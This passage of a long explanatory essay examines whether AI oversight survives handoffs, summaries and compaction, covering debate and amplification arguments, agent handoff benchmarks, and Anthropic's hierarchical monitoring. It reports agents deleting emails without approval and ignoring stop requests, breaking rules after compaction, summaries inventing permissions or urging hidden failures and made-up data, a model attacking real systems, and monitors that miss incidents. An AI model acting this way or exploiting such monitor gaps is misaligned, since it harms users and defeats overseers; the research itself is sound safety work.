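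Checking still takes a lot of work when each paper's reliability is itself a question that needs an argument. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of five levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,000 runs are enough to catch it 95% of the time. That is much less work than examining all of the roughly 9.5 billion points at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at every level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only through questions and answers.

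A majority rule would also have protected true claims from Ought's judges. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and judges are wrong about 5% of the papers, they will still count about 64 in favour. But the theorems assume that a judge who looks at a small claim gives the right answer. In the film experiment, judges sometimes got small claims wrong because the quotation they saw meant something else in the full review. A stable argument can tolerate a few such mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that affects most of the evidence. Barnes admired the 2025 paper but did not think it solved the original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones when both are long and fragile, and the new method rejects both.

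### Whether people can divide hard problems at all

Wentworth thought the failure of Ought's relay was predictable from ordinary working life. In 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant, he argued that most people in bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is difficult. One of his examples is a business owner who drafts a contract with a lawyer. She knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. An owner who was also an expert on contracts would usually write a better one than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this coordination problem.

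He accepts that people can divide some work very well, as on a production line. But a plan for making AI safe would have to divide many problems into smaller ones, and a single problem that people can't divide could spoil the result. An engineer who shared his doubts said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The engineer thought the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as long on it.

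Before anyone played the relay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted that it would be very slow on hard puzzles and that the fifth person might solve an easier one without using the notes. He was more hopeful about AI, because copies of one model have less reason for office politics and can all use a method of working together that somebody has developed once, at great expense if necessary. Wentworth agreed that a shared method was a real advantage and said that people should test it on humans. The relay could not test this because its players were mostly beginners with no agreed method. The mystery experiments, in which the designers supplied a method, give Shah's view some support.

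The two sides also disagreed about why organisations fail. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out that economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms by the conflicting interests of the people in them, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth replied that people with the same goals still struggle to tell each other what things cost. A supporter gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection. They saved most of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This worked because the housemates only needed to know a single number, but reviewers who pass on the reason for a decision can rarely reduce it to one.

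Wentworth's examples are about producing things, and the work of judging them might be easier to divide. The owner could check the finished contract for what she wanted, while the lawyer checked that a court would enforce it. Together they would find many faults, but they would probably miss a clause that looks harmless to the owner because she doesn't know its legal effect and normal to the lawyer because he doesn't know her plans. The 48-hour retry in the payment program was a fault of that kind.

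Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a deeper objection to iterated amplification. MIRI published it with Christiano's replies in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky imagines a huge organisation of well-meaning people who each work for one day and never see the work as a whole. They know arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, one with no simple everyday analogy, unless they were following instructions they did not understand. If nobody in the organisation understands the method, he argues, nobody can tell whether it is being used for good or bad, so the workers' good intentions have no effect on what the organisation does.

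Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy system. He argued that dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation (searching for actions that score well by some measure), and he hoped to start with weak agents that do none of the dangerous kinds and combine them without introducing any. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes, but he thought that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers. He hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and to use them to test whether people can divide hard thinking at all.

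Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A reviewer who asks whether each step helps to solve the cube could approve every step. Ought's judges overlooked something missing, while this reviewer would overlook something extra, but in both cases the step being judged looks valid. Christiano's answer was to use a more capable AI system as the overseer and give it access to the internal workings of the system it is checking, which is far more than any note would contain. He described that as a hard problem in its own right.

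## What AI agents lose when one takes over from another

Researchers who study AI agents can pause a half-finished task, have several successors continue from the same point with different notes, and compare the results. Hospitals can't make this comparison because they can hand over a particular patient on a particular night only once. Almost all of the AI experiments measure how well an agent continues a task, though a few of the results are also relevant to judging.

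### Four ways to take over a program

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software with hidden tests that show whether a repair works. An agent running a model called Qwen began each task. The researchers saved the state of its work after its first change to the program, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Only 31 of the runs reached the last of these stages, so there were 181 interruption points in all. At each one, a successor received the original task and one of the following:

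1. The half-finished files alone.
2. The files and the full trace, a log of what the first agent had done and seen.
3. The files and a free summary of the log.
4. The files and a structured note, with fields such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step.

Three successor models tried all four versions, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events (the agent's actions and the results it got back) and the share of tasks solved.

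| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full trace | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Compared with leaving a successor only the files, the full trace cut the median number of events by 57% to 59%, and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Successors with only the files had to work out why the first agent had changed them and often reran its tests. The notes were effective for their length. A successor started with about 87,000 characters of text when given the full trace, about 10,000 when given either kind of note, and 7,200 when given no account of the earlier work. Excluding those 7,200 characters, the notes were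 roughly a thirtieth as long as the trace.

Notes raised the success rate less than the trace did. The trace raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three models. With notes, the gain was significant only for Devstral, at about 10 points. Qwen gained 4 or 5 points and Gemma 1 or 2, which could be chance. KC and Budathoki made nine of these comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so the trace's smaller gains, for Qwen and Gemma, are also less certain than they look.

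Some of the gains also came from cases that needed no further work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers stopped it, and the successor only had to leave the solution alone. Devstral spoiled 14 of these 61 solutions when it had only the files, but only one with a free summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. In the 110 cases where the work was unfinished, successors solved 14% to 24% with only the files and 24% to 28% with the best alternative for each model. Gemma did slightly worse on unfinished work with either kind of note than with none.

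The 61 finished cases are the part of the experiment closest to oversight, because they required a model to judge whether another's work was already correct. They suggest that a short note can greatly help a weak model, though Qwen and Gemma rarely misjudged finished work even without one. But Devstral may simply have believed a note that happened to be right. A reviewer also has to notice when a note is wrong. KC and Budathoki found successors that trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continued its unproductive approach, despite instructions to check the notes against the files.

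Neither kind of note was clearly better. In one case, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note listed the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial repair. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received it failed, while those given the summary or the trace succeeded. The models were small open ones, far behind the best of late 2026. A stronger successor might need less help or get more out of a long trace.

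### Structured state and recent messages at equal length

A full trace contains more than a note partly because it is longer. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of handoff of the same length. One was the end of the transcript, word for word. The other was a "structured state", in which GPT-4.1 set out the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. They tested six receiving models on their benchmark, HSC-Bench, which has 1,039 tasks.

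In 300 of the tasks, the receiver had to find the code relevant to a fault that another agent had begun to investigate. All six models did better with the structured state. It contained 93% of the relevant file names the first agent had come across, while the end of the transcript contained 13%, because the first agent had usually moved on to other files by then.

The other 739 tasks are invented situations, such as a customer's order whose delivery address an earlier agent has already changed. Each task has 8 to 17 requirements. Most requirements concern what the receiver reports, but some concern what it does, such as not changing the address again. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

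| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct answers about the current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The narrative summary did worse than the unsummarised end of the transcript. The comparison was a little unfair to the summary. The researchers cut off 284 of the 739 summaries to fit the length limit, and for some tasks GPT-4.1 had information about which fields the final report would need when it wrote the structured state but not when it wrote the summary. In the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured state still led, by an average of 3 points instead of 5.4. This is cleaner evidence for fixed fields than the hospital studies of I-PASS, because no training or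 supervision came with the form. However, the same researchers chose both the fields and the requirements, and both are about facts, commitments and completed actions. A form would probably help less with questions its designers had not thought of.

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks, compared with 48% with the structured state. Most of its failures therefore had little to do with what the note left out. Working out the current state from a long record is hard in itself, so a fresh reviewer's mistakes may not all come from the handoff.

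With the structured state, the average score of one receiver, Kimi K2, fell from 82.8% to 79.5%, but the share of tasks where it met every requirement rose from 27.5% to 36.5%. The share rose because the model completed many answers that had been nearly right, while the average fell because it did much worse on some other tasks, mainly those that involved using tools. For oversight, the share of perfect tasks is often the more useful figure, because a single missing fact can reverse a verdict.

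That figure also depends on which requirements are on the list. When Li and colleagues added one more, that a particular field of the report should match the order's status, the structured state's advantage became a disadvantage for five of the six models. Claude Sonnet 5 went from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 10. Most of these losses could be due to chance, but adding one requirement changed the results enough that the original gains should be read with caution.

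Keeping a fact in the handoff does not ensure that the receiver acts on it. In 19 tasks, both versions of the handoff explicitly recorded that the address change was done, yet receivers with the structured state repeated it in 2 of 114 runs. Receivers with the transcript never repeated it, but the difference is too small to attribute to the structured state.

### Compaction and working notes

Most handoffs between AI agents happen within a single job, through compaction. When an agent's history approaches the size of the context window, the software pauses the agent, has a model (usually the same one) summarise the work so far, and replaces the older history with the summary. This puts the agent in much the same position as a new reviewer working from notes. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that a compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

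According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long jobs rather than a last resort. Engineers often compact the history well before the context window is full, because long inputs make models less accurate even when they contain everything relevant.

Many agents also keep *working notes* in files outside the context window. In *StateHarness* (2026), a programming agent records its current focus and keeps a log of important changes, tests and decisions, including rejected assumptions and the reasons for rejecting them. It also tracks procedures that go wrong. After a second failure with the same cause it must check the procedure's results, and after a third it should avoid the procedure. In the payment case, Ines left the failed attempt out of her note, and a log like this has an obvious place to record it.

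How much an agent can recover after a compaction depends heavily on such files. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) showed an agent ten facts once, including a rollback deadline, then deleted the file that contained them. Of 108 later summaries, 106 contained none of the ten. When a separate store supplied the facts again after each compaction, the agent always had all ten. Without that store, the agent eventually pieced together its own notes from files the software had left on disk. A summariser has little reason to keep a deadline that nobody has asked about, so it is in the same position as Alice in the INDEX problem.

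### Instructions that summaries leave out

Compaction seems almost harmless when measured only by whether agents finish their work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small models, and made them compact their histories at different lengths. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same whether compaction came early or late. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks.

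The program-building tasks had three rules against cheating, which barred the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary had already lost about one of the three rules, the tenth nearly two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omitted a rule, the next summary had nothing to copy it from. The summaries lost rules even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

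Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent can reread its progress in its files, but the rules appeared only in the first message. The explanation fits what they found in 44 real sessions between programmers and AI agents. The next summary preserved 81% of the users' 269 instructions, but the losses were very uneven.

| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
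|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

This is bad for oversight because a reviewer can often see what an agent built but needs the instructions to know whether the agent was allowed to build it that way. But in the program-building tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7, so better models may solve part of the problem.

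Other studies found much greater losses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long histories and found that only 17% survived on average. Their summarisers were mostly small open models, and each instruction usually appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material. When the history was only 10,000 tokens long, the best summarisers kept about 90% in one of the settings. The 81% from real sessions is probably closer to what users of a leading programming agent experience, but it covers a single compaction, and long jobs involve many. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 53% of a project's constraints were lost after three rounds of compaction, including a client's veto on a piece of software and a choice of server region made for legal reasons. The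 model went ahead with its defaults and gave no sign of uncertainty. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), only 36% of corrections to procedure survived three rounds.

### Acting without the instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Her message, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox and that she ran to her computer to stop it. The agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain what happened, because the agent also carried on after she sent it several messages telling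 it to stop.

Wang and colleagues staged a similar situation 100 times with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and an agent working from that description might well delete emails despite a reminder.

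Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agents never broke a rule while they could see it. After one compaction of their context into a summary, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% who took the forbidden action when there was no rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for rules against things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. When Chen removed a rule from a summary by hand, one model broke it 60% of the time, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back, which is strong evidence that the missing rule caused them. The 30% rate is partly due to Chen keeping the summaries very short. In a separate comparison, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words and 23% in summaries limited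 to 15.

How often an agent broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. An organisation that wants reliable handoffs may therefore gain more by choosing a better model to write the summaries than by choosing a better model to take over.

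None of these studies tested whether a reviewer given the shortened history could tell if the agent had done anything wrong. The same loss could be more serious in a review, because a reviewer who is missing a rule will approve an agent's breach of it. If the agent and the reviewer both depend on summaries of the same history, they may well be missing the same rule, and then the review won't catch the breach that the agent's own missing information makes more likely.

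### Decisions and permissions that change

A summary can also misstate what an agent had decided. Users complain that after compaction, agents revive approaches they had already rejected, redo finished work, or act on plans that still await approval. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines one such case in detail. A user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent worked out that an add-on could intercept the program's copy function and settled on that plan, but compaction came before it had written any code. Afterwards, it told the user that the plan was impossible and built something else.

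The researchers restarted the agent many times from the moment before compaction. With compaction switched off, it kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With an ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The agent had earlier doubted whether the plan could work and had resolved the doubt, but 26 of the 35 summaries contained the flat claim that it could not be done. The summariser had no access to the private reasoning in which the agent had made its decision. Like Ines's "The change is safe", these summaries distorted certainty, but they did so by replacing the agent's answer to an open question with a firm no. Some agents then described the verdict as one they had confirmed themselves.

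A different method, which kept the agent's visible messages word for word and in order, preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs. It still preserved it in 40 of 70 runs when the agent could not look up its old reasoning, apparently because the messages showed where the investigation had been heading. Woolford and Suzuki designed this method themselves and tested it on a single case, so it may work less well elsewhere. But they registered their predictions in advance, and the result was even clearer with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with their method and in none with ordinary summaries.

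Summaries sometimes contain false permissions and restrictions too. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes an invented task in which a man called Ben Mehta approved a change of name and then withdrew his approval. The agent still described the approval as valid in its summary, and its successor made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, no successor made the change. When Chu tested two small open models on new tasks, false permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and false restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs of a later set, though Chu decided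 on the first comparison after seeing the data.

Vague wording in the agents' standing instructions was part of the cause. The instructions included "Some actions need approval", which the agents tended to apply to actions that needed none. Adding a sentence that explained where such requirements come from cut false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Chu also cites a more worrying finding by OpenAI, that some summaries that models wrote for themselves during training included instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. These were 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

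Unsupported statements like these can cause an agent to fail. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Nothing the agent had seen supported 22 of those entries, and the evidence contradicted another three. The analysis covers only failures, so it does not show how often agents act on an unsupported entry without harm.

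### Keeping the rules separate

The simplest remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and add any constraint to a list, which the software attached after every compaction. More than 90% of the constraints survived. In a test with two possible answers, agents chose the one that respected the constraint 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. Chen's version copied the rules word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, the agents still carried out 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

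Anyone who designs decomposed oversight could do the same with little effort by giving every reviewer the original instructions. In the payment case, Ruth would have had the finance manager's message about never charging a customer twice. But the method works only for rules that somebody has stated and that software can recognise as rules. Suppose the reviewer of the deleted invoices had a list that said "never delete files without the owner's permission". The owner's email giving that permission would not be on the list, because it is a single fact and not a standing rule. She would still raise a false alarm, and she might be more confident in it because a written rule supported her.

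## Judging AI work from summaries of it

Ruth relied on a note for what Ines had read, but she could read the release settings herself. Someone who supervises AI agents often has only the note. The record may run to millions of sessions, so the supervisor judges a summary, or a summary of summaries, and opens the sessions themselves only if something worries her. A bad summary can therefore give her the wrong facts, and it can also lead her to the wrong part of the record or give her no reason to open it.

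### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tested this kind of supervision on novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole books using feedback from people who had not read them. Christiano was one of the researchers, and the project was a simplified form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program did the splitting. For a typical book, the method worked like this:

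1. The program cut the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It could also see its summaries of earlier passages, as far as they fitted.
3. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group.
4. They repeated this until a single summary of at most 384 tokens covered the whole book, at about a three-hundredth of its length.

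People gave feedback on one summary at a time, by writing a better one or by choosing between two of the model's attempts. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took another hour. Giving one piece of feedback took less than a fiftieth of that total time.

To save this time, people judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Above the lowest level, that text was the model's own earlier summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. A person judging the next level up would have had no reason to mark the proposal as a mistake. Wu and colleagues would have liked people to check the book when the summaries were confusing, but this would have complicated the work, and their models could take in only 2,048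 tokens at once.

To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but its average was well below that of human-written summaries. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than those for any separate step. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to errors that built up from one level to the next, although whole books may simply be harder to summarise. People who saw one step at a time could approve most of the steps and still end up with a poor summary.

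Some failures result from a combination of steps. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build up through details too small for a chapter summary. An agent's log could similarly contain many small liberties, none worth reporting alone.

The summaries were more useful when the model knew the question in advance. In a sample of 100 questions about books and films, the final summary contained a correct answer to 29 when the model had the question at every step, and to 10 when it did not. The researchers marked these answers themselves, and some of the texts were from the wrong book, so the exact figures matter less than the difference. One would expect this difference from the INDEX problem, in which Alice can write a far shorter message if she knows which fact Bob needs.

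Leading models can now read a whole novel at once, so summarising one no longer requires a tree. AI developers have since applied the same method to the record of everything their customers do with a product, which no model can read at once.

### From a single exchange to a pattern of use

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts, and a single exchange may not show which. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explained in February 2025 how the company looks for such patterns:

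1. A model reads one exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and reduces it to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes an overview. It describes the kinds of use, assesses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges.
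3. A member of staff reads the overview. If she agrees that the user may have broken the rules, she reads the cited messages and a random sample of the others.

The overview can show that one user has clicked on adverts all day, which no single exchange would reveal. It can also catch harms that nobody listed beforehand. Anthropic told the model to report anything plainly harmful, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover.

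Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. If a user has 300 exchanges and 2% of the summaries leave out something important, six summaries are inadequate. Those six hardly matter if the user runs a click farm, because the other 294 show the same behaviour. If only one exchange is harmful, though, the supervisor depends on its summary including the harm and on the overview mentioning that one exchange out of 300. Summaries of summaries are therefore better for finding repeated behaviour than a single serious act, although Anthropic also runs classifiers that check exchanges one by one.

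The 98% figure may also overstate how useful the summaries are for finding patterns, because staff compared each summary only with its own exchange. If the same advert's web address appeared in all 300 exchanges, it might be the best evidence of fraud. But it might look trivial in any one exchange, and a summary that left it out could still count as complete.

Anthropic found the overviews harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable in practice but give no figure. Staff went back to the original messages only when an overview looked suspicious, so they could find false alarms but not users whose overviews wrongly looked harmless.

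### Which cases reach a person

Anthropic also monitors agents that its employees use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor was checking at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its programming agent, Claude Code, carried out for most staff. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full sessions a week, or one for every 500 flags. The supervisor had caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions containing subtle attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the second model's filtering.

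Two months later, Anthropic published results for a newer version of the system, which monitored a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read whole exchanges, and passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. When staff planted five sessions of bad behaviour in a day's traffic, it passed on four. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring whether they still passed on real problems.

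The system alerted researchers to several of the model's most dangerous actions, and to instances of dishonesty that nobody had found by other means. But on two occasions the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from the company's computing cluster, and the system didn't alert researchers to either, even though the first monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because its designers had instructed it to concentrate on routes to much more serious harm. That focus makes the filter unsuitable for checking whether an agent deleted things it should have left alone, as in the case of the invoices.

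Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Some environments rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. In some cases the checks flagged a flawed environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in use for longer than it should have. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could handle them, which may have made hasty dismissals more likely. Anthropic gives no rate for these mistakes, but said in August 2026 that it was tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

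Sometimes no flag reaches a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic could therefore find the worrying exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts, which it had kept.

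Investigators who know exactly what they are looking for may not need summaries. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, after a mistake left the tests connected to the internet. It had reviewed about 141,000 transcripts found by an AI agent, but the agent had missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained any. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The scan discarded 98% of the transcripts, much as the filter for Mythos Preview discarded 95% of its flags. But checking whether a transcript contains a web address is far easier than checking whether a summariser has understood what matters.

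### Overstatement in a single summary

All these systems depend on how faithfully a model summarises one document. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader:

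- It turns a result about a particular number or share of people into a claim about people in general.
- It turns a result in the past tense into a claim in the present tense.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Ines made the second kind of change when she turned "saw no double charges" in 200 simulated failures into "The change is safe".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Asking for accuracy also made broad conclusions more common across the models they tested with different instructions. A similar instruction had slowed the drift in meaning in the earlier experiment with rumours. It may not have helped here because a model can avoid false statements and still drop the words that limit a true one.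 Lowering the temperature cut the odds of a broad conclusion by about three quarters.

Overstatement seems avoidable. Expert summaries in a medical newsletter were not significantly broader than the articles they described, but the models' summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The Claude models did much better than most of the others, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad a conclusion was, not whether it was wrong. A change of tense is often harmless, but it matters more in a report on an agent's tests, because the supervisor may need to know the limits of those tests.

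Mistakes in summaries can lead AI judges to wrong verdicts. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), agents attempted each task several times, a model wrote a narrative of each attempt, and an AI judge used the narratives to pick the best attempt. On 159 tasks with at least one success and one failure, the judge chose correctly 78.4% of the time according to automatic scoring. That figure rose to 92.8% after people checked the disputed cases, because the automatic scoring accepted only one solution to each task. Eight of the 12 remaining errors came from false narratives, for instance because the model had missed small details of text on the screen.

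The other four errors came from a handoff between two agents. One completed part of the task by writing code, and the other failed to recognise the changes and overwrote them. The judge preferred these failed attempts to successful ones in which the first agent finished the whole task in one step, apparently because the activity on screen gave it a richer narrative. Auditors who wrote the longest memos had also reached the most lenient judgements.

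### Judges who see more of the record

It is hard to find a study that gives some judges a summary and others the full record of the same work, so the case for either rests on less direct evidence.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) compares AI judges that see different amounts of the same work, including one that sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Suppose an agent refunds the right amount but skips a required check on whether the customer is eligible. Its reply is the same as if it had done the check, so no judge, however capable, could find the fault from the reply alone. The paper also pairs each faulty run with an otherwise identical run that has no fault, which guards against a common error in measuring judges. A judge that flags 30% of the faulty runs may seem to have detected some of the faults, but if it also flags 30% of the faultless runs, it is not distinguishing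 between them.

Selecting parts of the record for a judge doesn't reliably help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a judge called WebJudge on 931 attempts at phone tasks. WebJudge lists the key points of the task, scores every screenshot for relevance, and decides from the list of actions and the screenshots it keeps. It was right 87.6% of the time, about three percentage points less often than a simple judge built on the same model, and used 20 times as many tokens. But 92.2% of the attempts it approved had succeeded, compared with 88.3% for the simple judge, so a supervisor who worries more about wrong approvals than wrong rejections might prefer WebJudge.

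Even the full record is of little use to a judge that doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. *AgentHorizon* (2026) uses pairs of instructions that differ in one subtle requirement, so that the same work satisfies one and fails the other. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged complete records without the instruction, it called 98.9% of them successful, whichever instruction applied. The failures were deliberately near misses, and a judge would probably notice a crash without any instruction. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer could miss a failure if a summary keeps everything an agent did but omits the rule it broke. Even with the instruction, the main judges identified harmful side effects less often than any other type of failure.

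Evidence can also be harder to find in a long record. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of a set of difficult cases, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. That set had only 20 cases, and in another set, doubling the harmless activity from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens made no difference. A summary might have helped with the difficult cases if it had kept the few lines that contained the evidence.

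Some parts of the record can mislead a judge. In the most serious of the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating in its private reasoning that they were simulated. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor concluded from it that nobody had been harmed and would have missed the incident. Other copies of the same model, shown the results of each action without anything that came before, were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. In this case, a summary that gave the results of the agent's actions without its explanations might have been safer than the full record. Similarly, doctors in the Basel trial did better when they had not heard the family doctor's wrong diagnosis.

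People who oversee agents also struggle when they have plenty of information. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they saw a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. This suggests that a better format alone may not fix summaries for supervisors.

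In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that did tasks for them. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied widely between tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

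## Letting the next reviewer consult the record or ask questions

The central argument against decomposed oversight depends on a fresh reviewer having only the note and her own part of the record. The shop can change this by linking the note to the record or by letting Ruth, the next reviewer, question Ines, who wrote the note. It can also give the reviewers overlapping parts of the record or have one person review everything. All of these take more work than a note, and links and questions help only if Ruth realises that something may be missing.

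### Links and pointers

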